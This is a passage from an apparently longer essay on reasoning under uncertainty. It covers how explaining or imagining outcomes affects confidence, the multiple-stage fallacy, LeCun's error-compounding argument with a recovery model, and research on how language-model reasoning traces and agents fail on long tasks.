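The improvement in calibration was statistically significant only in the group that wrote just a reason against their answer. Calibration improved by the same amount in the group that wrote one reason for and one against, so we shouldn't conclude that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit. Writing only a supporting reason changed almost nothing.

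Giving a supporting reason did not raise confidence, which seems at odds with the explanation effect, since a supporting reason is a small explanation. This is probably because these people had chosen the answer themselves, whereas baseball fans told to explain an Expos win had not yet made up their minds. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that people already think of supporting reasons when they judge how likely an answer is to be right, so these people were told to do something they were already doing.

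People had trouble writing reasons against their chosen answers. Of the 66 people asked to do so, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. When people had to write one reason for and one against, the reason against often only qualified the reason for. Participants in the first experiment also rated the strength of every reason. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. Even people who had written down opposing evidence took almost no account of its strength when deciding how confident to be on a particular question.

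### Explaining a different outcome

People can consider alternatives by giving reasons against an answer or by explaining a different outcome. In the baseball experiment, some fans explained an Expos win and then a win by a second team, which was the Cardinals, the Cubs or the Florida Marlins. The Cardinals and the Cubs were plausible winners, but the Marlins were in their first season, and fans in the control group expected them to finish last or close to it.

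| What the fans explained | Average chance given to the Expos | Confidence in the Expos prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 46% | 8.1 |
| Expos | 69% | 9.5 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 7.8 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 8.0 |
| Expos, then a different team of their choice | 45% | 7.5 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 9.2 |

Explaining one alternative outcome removed the effect if the alternative was plausible, but left it almost intact if it was implausible. Fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win did not rank that team much higher than other fans did. They raised their ranking of the Phillies, who were leading at the time, even though nobody had told them to consider that team. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a plausible rival leads people to think about further possibilities, whereas failing to find a good case for an implausible one, the Marlins, reassures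 them that the first outcome was right.

These results count against a simple version of the claim that every plausible step adds confidence, because the content of the additional reasoning mattered more than its amount. Fans who explained two plausible winners were less confident in the Expos than those who explained one. Adding a second explanation about the Marlins also took extra work but had almost no effect.

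Whether people come up with the possibilities themselves also seems to matter. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 study by Koehler in which participants either generated their own hypotheses before making predictions or evaluated ones the experimenter supplied. Those who generated their own considered more alternatives and were less overconfident.

Considering alternatives does not always correct inflated estimates. In the word-association studies, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork tried several ways of making people consider other responses, and the estimates remained inflated. Looking again at the stated response may bring back the meaning that made it seem obvious. Baseball fans, by contrast, were comparing teams in a contest that only one could win, which makes it easier to see that a better chance for one team means a worse chance for another.

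### When more detail makes an event less plausible

Thinking about an event repeatedly usually makes it easier to picture, which tends to make possible future events seem likelier. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, found that repeatedly imagining alternatives to past events made those alternatives seem less likely. Participants recalled events from their own lives. A week later, they imagined alternatives, such as a friend's credit card working at a cinema where it had failed. The next day they imagined some of these alternatives once more and others four more times, and then rated them.

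The analysis covered 30 students and included only alternatives they had probably not thought of before the study. Students found the alternatives they had repeated four times more detailed and easier to imagine, but less plausible, than those they had repeated once. For better versions of bad events, the average rating for detail was 3.11 out of 5 after one repetition and 3.62 after four, while the average for plausibility was 2.89 after one and 2.59 after four. Worse versions of good events and neutral changes showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in plausibility.

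De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an imagined past with what they remember, so they notice more departures from the facts as the imagined version gains detail. They have no such record to compare with an imagined future. The drop in plausibility was modest and the study did not directly test this explanation, but it shows that an imagined event can become less plausible as it becomes more vivid. The decimal conversion in the trace about 66666 served a similar purpose to memory by giving the model an independent result to compare with its answer.

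### Whether scenario training makes forecasts worse

Most of these experiments measured how likely an outcome seemed, and few could check the estimates against many real events. A forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence community allowed that check. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years, in which participants gave probabilities for 199 geopolitical outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The researchers' team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to different kinds of training so it could compare their accuracy.

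In the first year, some forecasters received scenario training, some probability training and some none. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the training also had forecasters question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and consider the best and worst cases.

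Probability training taught forecasters to start with how often similar events had happened before. It also taught them to average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence.

Scenario training improved accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters with scenario training did better than those with none, and that forecasters with probability training did better still. Those without training were also the most overconfident. Chang and colleagues analysed a smaller set of 384 first-year forecasters, each of whom had answered more than 30 questions, and found no difference between the two courses. The average Brier score was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either kind, an improvement of about 10%. (The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its scores run from 0 to 2, and answering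 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.)

In both analyses, training people to think in scenarios did not make their forecasts less accurate overall. The analyses differ on whether probability training was better. The 2014 analysis found a small advantage for it, and that result deserves somewhat more weight because the sample was larger. Among people who forecast alone, the average score in the last week of a question was 0.29 with either kind of training and 0.31 with none.

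The scenario course, however, taught people to produce several futures and keep their probabilities consistent, which is much closer to the remedy in the baseball experiment than to the exercise that caused the problem. The untrained group took no alternative course, so some of the benefit may have come from spending 45 minutes on any sensible advice about forecasting. Untrained forecasters were also free to invent scenarios of their own. The result therefore counts against a general distrust of scenarios, but it provides little evidence about people who develop a single detailed one.

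In the fourth year, forecasters with training could tick boxes to show which of ten principles from their course had guided a forecast. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts based on comparison classes, meaning similar past cases, were the most accurate. This may mean that comparison classes help, but forecasters chose both their questions and their principles, so comparison classes may have been easiest to find for predictable events. Still, the finding fits the baseball-pitching arithmetic, in which the missing information was how often similar teams lose.

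### Readers of AI explanations

Koehler's account still applies when people read an AI model's explanation instead of building their own, because following an argument for an answer requires them to consider, at least briefly, how that answer could be true. The model also selects the answer to be considered, much as the experimenter did in the baseball study.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, together with explanations, and asked how likely the answers were to be right. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

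The researchers also reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was. Readers' confidence then moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So both the length of an explanation and the uncertainty expressed in it affect readers.

An explanation of this kind supports one answer. A full reasoning trace often includes doubts, checks and answers that the model later abandons, so a longer trace may not affect readers in the same way. If readers respond as the baseball fans did, they should become less sure of the final answer when the trace includes a serious case for a plausible alternative. An equally long trace could leave them as confident as before if its only alternatives were weak ones, like the Marlins.

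## When a chain of steps is a joint claim and when it is not

Someone who forecasts that an earthquake will crack a dam and flood a valley is wrong if the flood comes from a hurricane. The forecast claims that all of these events will happen, so its probability is their joint probability. A reasoning trace is usually just a way to reach an answer. If a user asks how many bits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, "19 bits" is correct even if some of the steps before it are wrong.

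The argument's first premise, that the joint probability of the steps falls as steps are added, therefore matters to the user only to the extent that the answer depends on every step being right.

### From the steps to the answer

A trace contains either no wrong steps or at least one, and the answer can be right in both cases. Adding the two cases gives

P(answer right) = P(all steps right) × P(answer right given all steps right) + P(some step wrong) × P(answer right given some step wrong)

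Suppose a trace has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors in different steps are independent. All ten are right with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If the steps together determine the answer, it is right whenever they all are. (The trace about 66666 began with three true lines that did not determine the answer, so the inference from them to "20 bits" also counts as a step, and it was wrong.) Suppose the trace still reaches the right answer in a fifth of the other 40% of cases. This adds 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08, so the answer is right with probability of about 0.68.

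In this example, about 12% of the right answers come from flawed traces, so a right answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound. How often a flawed trace reaches the right answer depends on the question. On a four-choice question, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. But an error in a long multiplication almost always makes the product wrong, unless the model corrects it or a later error happens to cancel it.

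Shortening a trace also differs from shortening a scenario. If a forecaster deletes the cracked dam, the remaining claim is broader and at least as likely as the original. If a model leaves out a line of working, the claim in its answer stays the same, and the model must still find the product of five and four, now without writing it down. The fair comparison is therefore between solving a problem in ten written steps and solving it in fewer. We cannot determine from the arithmetic of joint probability which goes wrong more often.

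### What uncertain premises guarantee

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) asks what someone should think about the conclusion of a valid argument if they believe its premises but are not sure of them. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Part of the answer is the theorem that the conclusion's uncertainty (the probability that it is false) is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The philosopher Ernest Adams based a logic of probability on this theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

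The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of at least one false premise can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. So if ten premises each have a 0.05 probability of being false, we can be sure only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5.

This is lower than the 0.60 in the example above because the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. If no two errors occur together, the probability that all ten premises are true is exactly 0.5. If the errors always occur together, perhaps because they all come from one misreading of the question, that probability is 0.95, so a longer trace adds little risk when its mistakes share a cause.

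The conclusion can be as uncertain as the theorem allows. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each claim of the form "this ticket will lose" is 99% likely, but together the 100 claims imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine use this puzzle, the lottery paradox, to illustrate how much depends on the number of premises. But the conclusion may be very likely even when the theorem guarantees nothing, as with twenty premises that each have a 5% chance of being false.

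A refined version of the theorem gives less weight to premises the argument doesn't need. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one premise is indispensable, either of two others is enough to complete the argument, and a fourth is irrelevant. Their uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11. In the refined version, the irrelevant premise has no weight and the two interchangeable ones have half weight, so the upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty falls to 3/11. Similarly, a false line in a trace does no harm if the answer doesn't depend on it.

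### Chains and cables

Charles Sanders Peirce thought that philosophers should not reason in a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* quotes him recommending instead "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", as long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected. The philosopher Thomas Reid had already compared the many arguments for an ordinary belief, such as that Oliver Cromwell existed, to the fibres of a rope in 1785. His essay is now available in modernised English as *Reasoning* (2006).

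A chain of uncertain steps can be much less reliable than its weakest step. If ten independent steps each hold 95% of the time, all ten hold together only about 60% of the time.

A second route to the same answer changes this. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps and then solves it again by a different method, also in ten steps, with the same error rates. The probability that all twenty steps are right falls to 0.36. But the probability that at least one of the two routes is free of errors rises from 0.60 to 0.84. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, give a general formula for the benefit. If each step fails with probability e, a single line of 2k steps fails with probability

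1 − (1 − e)^(2k)

while two independent lines of k steps both fail with probability

(1 − (1 − e)^k)^2

With e at 0.05 and k at 5, the first figure is 40% and the second is 5%.

The routes have to be independent, and each must be enough to establish the answer on its own. Recounting the digits of 66666 and multiplying by four would have given 20 bits again, while converting the number to decimal exposed the mistake. If two routes disagree, the model also has to work out which to trust, so it may not get the full benefit.

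Viteri and DeDeo wanted to know why mathematicians are so sure of long proofs. They mapped 48 proofs written with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, as networks linking each claim to the claims it relies on. Most had more than 10,000 claims. They then simulated a fallible reader whose belief in each claim depended both on the claims that supported it and on the claims that followed from it. The reader began slightly inclined to believe the claims were true.

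With an error rate of 1% per step, the reader ended up more than 99% confident in most of the theorems, although a single chain of thousands of such steps would almost certainly contain an error. Confidence stayed high because the proofs reused the same claims, which created many paths between any two points, whereas a simple chain has only one.

However, the simulation models a reader's beliefs, and all the theorems were true. Viteri and DeDeo point out that a flawed proof may also lead to many reasonable-looking conclusions, and mathematicians could become confident in it for the same reason. Lines in a trace that support one another may therefore make the answer look more secure than it is.

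### Hume's doubts about long demonstrations

David Hume set out the worry about long reasoning in 1739, in the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* titled "Of scepticism with regard to reason". He argued that the rules of mathematics are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes, and nobody is completely sure of a very long sum. A long sum is only a series of additions of two numbers, so if each addition were certain, the total would be too. Hume concluded that even the simplest addition is less than certain, and that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

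*Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) separates this part of the argument, which is close to the premise about traces, from a more radical part that follows. Viteri and DeDeo calculate that if one step in 1,000 is wrong, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to fail. But Hume also describes what reduces the risk. Mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and more still when their friends approve of it. Merchants arrange their accounts so they do not have to rely on the accountant's skill alone.

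In the more radical part of his argument, Hume says that people who have allowed for their own fallibility should admit that this allowance may also be mistaken, then that the second allowance may be too, and so on without end. He argues that every new doubt weakens the original belief until nothing is left of it. He did not expect anyone to stop believing things, and he took the fact that people go on believing as evidence that belief does not come from reasoning alone. Other philosophers have mostly been unimpressed, and *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove's opinion that the argument is among the worst ever to fool a genius.

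Reid made two good objections. The first is that an endless series of reductions can have a finite total, just as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. If the first doubt leaves 90% of the confidence in a belief, the second leaves 99% of what remains, the third 99.9%, and so on, about 89% of the original confidence is left. The second is that reviewing a belief doesn't have to weaken it. Someone who looks for mistakes in a proof and finds none has reason to be more confident in it. Doubt about an estimate doesn't always count against the belief either, since a person who thinks they are right 90% of the time may be right more often.

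The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell made a related mistake. *The Probabilistic Regress* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) describes a debate of more than twenty years between Lewis and Hans Reichenbach. Lewis held that probabilities must rest on something certain. He thought that if one claim is only probable given a second, which is only probable given a third, and so on, multiplying the probabilities would bring the first claim's probability down to zero. Russell argued similarly in 1948. Reichenbach wrote to him that the calculation left out the chance that a claim is true even if the one supporting it is false. Russell conceded the point within weeks, but Lewis never did.

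The missing term can make a large difference. Suppose the first claim in a chain is certain, and each later claim is 90% likely if the one before it is true and 30% likely if it is false. Multiplying 0.9 for each of twenty links gives the last claim a probability of 12%. Including the missing term raises that to 75%, and it stays there however long the chain becomes. In a chain of exact calculations, a result is almost never right if the previous one was wrong, so the 30% would fall close to zero and simple multiplication would be nearly correct.

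### Four kinds of step

A new line in a trace may or may not compound errors the way a new detail in a scenario does, depending on the line's role in the reasoning. In the invented example below, a model must predict whether a bridge under construction will open by the end of 2028.

| Kind of step | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalled fact | Work began in March 2024, and similar bridges took about five years. |
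| Calculation | Five years from March 2024 is March 2029. |
| Assumed event | The city will pay for faster work, and the contractor will add night shifts. |
| Check | Four of ten similar bridges opened within four years and nine months. |

The calculation adds no new condition that the world must meet, because five years from March 2024 is March 2029 whatever happens to the bridge. The model may get the date wrong, but if the answer needs the date, it runs that risk whether or not it writes the calculation out.

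Adding a recalled fact does not narrow the range of possible futures either, because the fact is already true or false. A true and relevant fact makes a right answer more likely, while a false one can ruin an otherwise sound trace. If the answer depends on calculations and recalled facts, they must all be right, and to that extent the premise applies to them.

A step acts like scenario detail only when it assumes an event and the model carries on as though that event will happen. Each such assumption limits the rest of the trace to futures in which the event happens. A line such as "if the contractor adds night shifts, the chance of opening in time is 60%" does not have this effect, because it assumes nothing about whether the contractor will add them.

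A check can raise or lower the probability that an answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 68% chance of being right, and a check flags half of all wrong answers and 5% of right ones. An answer that passes is then about 80% likely to be right, and one that fails about 18%. The weighted average of the two is still 68%, so the check improves accuracy only if the model does something useful after a failure, such as trying another method. A check that almost every answer passes, such as rereading the answer and declaring it fine, makes the trace longer but provides little information.

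Many lines in a trace fit none of these kinds, including the plans and expressions of doubt that Bogdan and colleagues counted. A sentence like "let me convert this to decimal" makes no claim that could be false, so counting it as another chance for error would exaggerate the risk.

### One story and the whole forecast

Suppose the model supports its forecast about the bridge with a single story: the city pays for faster work, the contractor adds night shifts, and the bridge opens in time. Each event has a probability of 0.6 given the ones before it, so the story has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. But the bridge can also open in time without the extra money or the night shifts.

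| Circumstances | Their probability | Chance of opening in time | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City pays, night shifts | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.216 |
| City pays, no night shifts | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.096 |
| City does not pay | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| All cases | 1.00 | | 0.412 |

The rows do not overlap and they cover every case, so their joint probabilities can be added. The bridge has a 41% chance of opening in time, almost twice the probability of the story. This is close to the rate for similar bridges, four in ten of which opened quickly enough.

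A trace with only the first row could mislead readers in either direction. Every event is more likely than not, so a reader may conclude that the bridge will probably open in time, which is too optimistic. A reader who multiplies the three probabilities and takes 21.6% as the forecast is too pessimistic, because the bridge could also open in time without night shifts.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

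Yudkowsky, who warned futurists about burdensome details, has also named the pessimistic reader's mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who commits it divides the path to an outcome into many stages, gives each a middling probability, multiplies the probabilities and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely.

The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

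Arbital lists several causes of the error. The probability for each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones, and a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than people had thought. People struggle to revise their views that much for a success they are only imagining. They also overlook ways of skipping a stage. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which a candidate with enough delegates would avoid. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by adding more stages.

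Small underestimates compound quickly. If ten stages each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the probability of all ten is 60%, but someone who cautiously puts each at 80% gets 11%.

As Arbital accepts, Trump's nomination does not show that 2% was a bad estimate in August 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% in March is stronger evidence, but it is not conclusive, because traders by then knew much more than the fact that Trump had passed four stages.

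Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. jefftk (2016), who wrote one of the estimates Yudkowsky criticised, disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*. That estimate was about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. It did use conditional probabilities, and jefftk saw only one realistic route to revival, so there were no important alternatives to add. jefftk also points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total.

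Businesses can measure those rates from thousands of past visitors, but nobody can do that for cryonics or an unusual candidate. Multiplying correct conditional probabilities is always valid, so jefftk is right that the problem is the numbers people put in. Yudkowsky's advice makes most sense where those numbers are untestable guesses.

People also make the opposite mistakes. van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, relates Yudkowsky's analysis to reports that people fail to multiply the probabilities along a chain of independent events. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If someone overestimates each chance as 20%, the result rises to 89%.

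Anyone who multiplies error rates along a reasoning trace can commit the multiple-stage fallacy too. The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study had 144 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of being right and the answer needed all of them, a model would solve the problem about once in 1,600 attempts. Reasoning models do far better. Their sentences may be right much more than 95% of the time, their answers may not need every sentence, or the models may correct many of their mistakes before answering.

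## Whether an early error spoils the rest of a trace

Multiplying together each step's chance of being correct gives a trace's chance of success only if every error is permanent, which is the argument's second premise. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made the best-known case that compounding errors make long texts almost certain to go wrong.

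### LeCun's argument

LeCun put the case on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in March 2023. LLMs are large language models, and "autoregressive" refers to the way they produce text one token at a time. The argument supposes that every token has a probability e of taking the text away from a correct answer, and that the text never returns. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

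(1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, a text of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance halves about every 70 tokens at this error rate, and about every 700 tokens if e is 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time.

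The algebra is right, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. Miranda lists three:

1. The error rate is the same for every token.
2. Errors are independent of one another.
3. The text never recovers from an error.

A constant error rate is unlikely, because most tokens in a trace are easy and most of the risk comes from a few. In the trace about 66666, the model was unlikely to get five times four wrong, but it miscounted the leading 6 as four bits. If errors happen only at such points, extra routine lines add almost no risk. Errors that share a cause are also not independent. They tend to occur in the same traces, so more traces have no errors than if the same number of errors were independent.

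LeCun's argument depends mostly on the assumption that a model can't recover from an error. The trace about 66666 is a counterexample, since the model wrote down 20 bits and still ended with 19. A better reason than his formula to expect errors to persist is that human text rarely contains the kinds of mistake a model makes, followed by a correction. After such a mistake, a model trained only to imitate human text has to continue from text unlike its training data. Reinforcement learning may help, because the model then learns from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to a 2015 paper. Reasoning models get a lot of this training, so LeCun's argument should apply to them least.

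Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under the same formula, small improvements in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible, even if the model never corrects an error. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693.

### Adding recovery to the model

Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each token, a text that is on track goes off with probability e, and a text that is off track returns with probability r. If p(n) is the chance of being on track after n tokens, then

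p(n + 1) = p(n) × (1 − e) + (1 − p(n)) × r

The first term covers texts that were on track and stayed there, and the second covers texts that recovered. The chance stops changing when p(n + 1) equals p(n), which happens at r/(e + r). Each token multiplies the remaining distance from that level by (1 − e − r). A text starts on track, at a distance of e/(e + r) above the level, so

p(n) = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^n

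With r at zero, this becomes LeCun's formula. The table shows the chance of being on track when e is 1%.

| Tokens | No recovery | r = 1% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | 95% |

With any recovery, the chance levels off instead of falling to zero, at a level that depends only on the ratio of r to e. A recovery rate of 20% per token means an average error lasts five tokens, which is very short in a trace where the check may come several paragraphs later. But if e is 0.1% and r is 2%, so that an average error lasts 50 tokens, the chance still levels off near 95%.

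This model is too optimistic if some errors are permanent, such as a misreading of the question that the AI never corrects. If e is 1% and r is 20%, as before, but one error in 20 is permanent, the chance of being on track is about 59% after 1,000 tokens and 9% after 5,000. The chance again declines exponentially, but more slowly. Whether a long trace stays on track therefore depends on how often errors become permanent rather than how often they happen.

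Miranda suggests testing which model better fits the success rates of real systems at different lengths, particularly systems that can check their steps with a program, but the post reports no result. Other researchers have measured how accuracy changes with length and what happens after a mistake.

### Chains of rules and chains of equalities

The simplest long reasoning task is a chain of rules. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 models lists of up to 128 rules of the form "if X0 then X1", "if X1 then X2" and so on, where the item names were meaningless. They then told the models that the first item was true and asked whether the last one was, with "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" as the possible answers. Each model got 20 chains of each length.

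Seven of the models were instruction-tuned, or trained to follow instructions, and here they had to answer briefly. All seven got all 20 of the longest chains right. Errors could still compound, because a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. If errors occurred at a constant rate and the models never recovered from them, 84% accuracy would mean one error in about 730 rules.

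A more serious problem is that the right answer was always "True", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored perfectly. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 tokens, too few to write out 128 rules. When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct, these models usually still answered "True" and almost never "Indeterminate". Their perfect scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well they follow a chain.

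The other nine were reasoning models, which could write long traces. Seven of them got at least 95% of the longest chains right, but one scored 85% and another 70%. So the clearest failures came from models that wrote out their reasoning. These models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the samples are too small to rank them.

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a harder task in which the right answer could be yes or no. They generated up to 144 variables and a random list of equalities between them, then asked whether two of the variables were equal. A question's depth is the smallest number of equalities that connect the two variables.

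Without a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on 4.4% of questions at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. Random guessing would be wrong on only 50%. Connected variables are always equal, so the model was probably answering "no" whenever the list did not link the two variables directly. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1, which wrote traces, was wrong on about 0.04% of questions at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7.

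If every link had the same small chance of error, an error rate of 0.04% at depth 3 would become only about 0.09% at depth 7. The actual rate was more than eight times that, so each link became riskier as the chain grew. Zheng and colleagues describe the rise as errors multiplying along the chain. But a model also has to find the right route through the list, which is harder when the route is longer, and that could explain the rise even if no mistake affected later steps.

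Writing the steps out still gave better results. With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate exceeded 90% on the hardest lists when it answered without a trace, but its highest rate was about 1% when it reasoned first.

### Continuing from a bad start

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a mistake by making models continue from the beginnings of their own failed attempts. Comparing accuracy at different lengths cannot show this directly. They used a general model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a reasoning model with 1.5 billion, and gave each one competition mathematics problems suited to its ability.

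The researchers collected 128 responses to each problem. Among responses to the same problem, longer ones were more often wrong. The long responses they read typically contained an early critical mistake, such as choosing the wrong method, and went on for many more tokens without recovering.

They then took the wrong responses, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each, and had the model continue from there several times. For most of these responses, continuing from just the first 20% made the model substantially less accurate than starting from scratch, and longer openings reduced accuracy further.

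Wang and colleagues conclude that a model rarely recovers from misguided early reasoning, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They counted relative drops in accuracy of more than 25% and, separately, of more than 75%. A fall from 40% to 29% would exceed the 25% threshold, although the model would still answer correctly in more than a quarter of its attempts.

The openings also came only from responses that ended in failure, so the sample left out early mistakes that a model repaired to reach a right answer. The experiment therefore shows that some bad openings are hard to recover from, but not what share of early mistakes are permanent. In another experiment, most reasoning traces recovered after researchers inserted hints into them.

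The models did better from scratch than from these openings, so they could often have solved the problem by starting over. Wang and colleagues trained models to do this. During training, a model continued from a partial attempt and could either give an answer or restart. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. A restart earned a reward equal to the estimated chance of solving the problem from the beginning, based on how continuations from other openings had turned out.

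Suppose those other continuations are right 40% of the time, wrong 40% of the time and restart the other 20%. If the model can restart as often as it likes, its eventual chance of a right answer is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or 50%. The expected reward for restarting is therefore 0.5, so the model should restart whenever its current attempt has less than a 50% chance of success.

Restarts rose from 0.5% of responses to more than 30%, and the models became more accurate than those given standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of generated text. The gains held for several models with up to 14 billion parameters. Long traces may therefore fail partly because models persist with a bad approach, and training can make them restart more often.

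### Mistakes in earlier answers

A mistake can also make new mistakes more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

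Accuracy then fell quickly. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The models were therefore making new errors more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

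Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The largest models lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but they too did worse when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a pattern of errors in its history.

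With self-conditioning, every error raises the chance of another. This breaks LeCun's first two assumptions and makes the outlook worse than he concluded. In the two-state model, e then grows as errors accumulate, which lowers the level at which accuracy settles.

By contrast, Qwen3 models that wrote a trace before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing the text, or because the conversation kept only the answers from earlier turns, not the traces. The new traces did not refer back to those answers, so the models apparently worked out each turn afresh. Removing the history also helped models that did not write traces.

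The experiment therefore shows that reasoning models can ignore mistakes in their earlier answers. It does not test whether they can ignore a mistake halfway through the trace they are writing, where the wrong line is still in the context. They might also reuse a false claim they have made, which is a different problem from adding numbers incorrectly.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing errors within one trace. Models received a whole list of words at once and had to give the total in a single response. The researchers looked for the longest list on which a model was right at least 80% of the time.

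| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

Large models that answered directly, without written reasoning, could not handle more than six words. A wrong addition normally makes the total wrong, so GPT-5 must have left only about one error uncorrected per 10,000 words. We can't tell from the result whether it made very few errors or corrected most of them, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who needs the total. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

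### How agents fail on longer tasks

Language models do some of their longest tasks as agents, using tools such as a code editor over many steps. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and compared their success with how long the tasks took people. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person explained the results about as well as METR's more complex curve.

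On this account, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing at one part means failing the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant half-life would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

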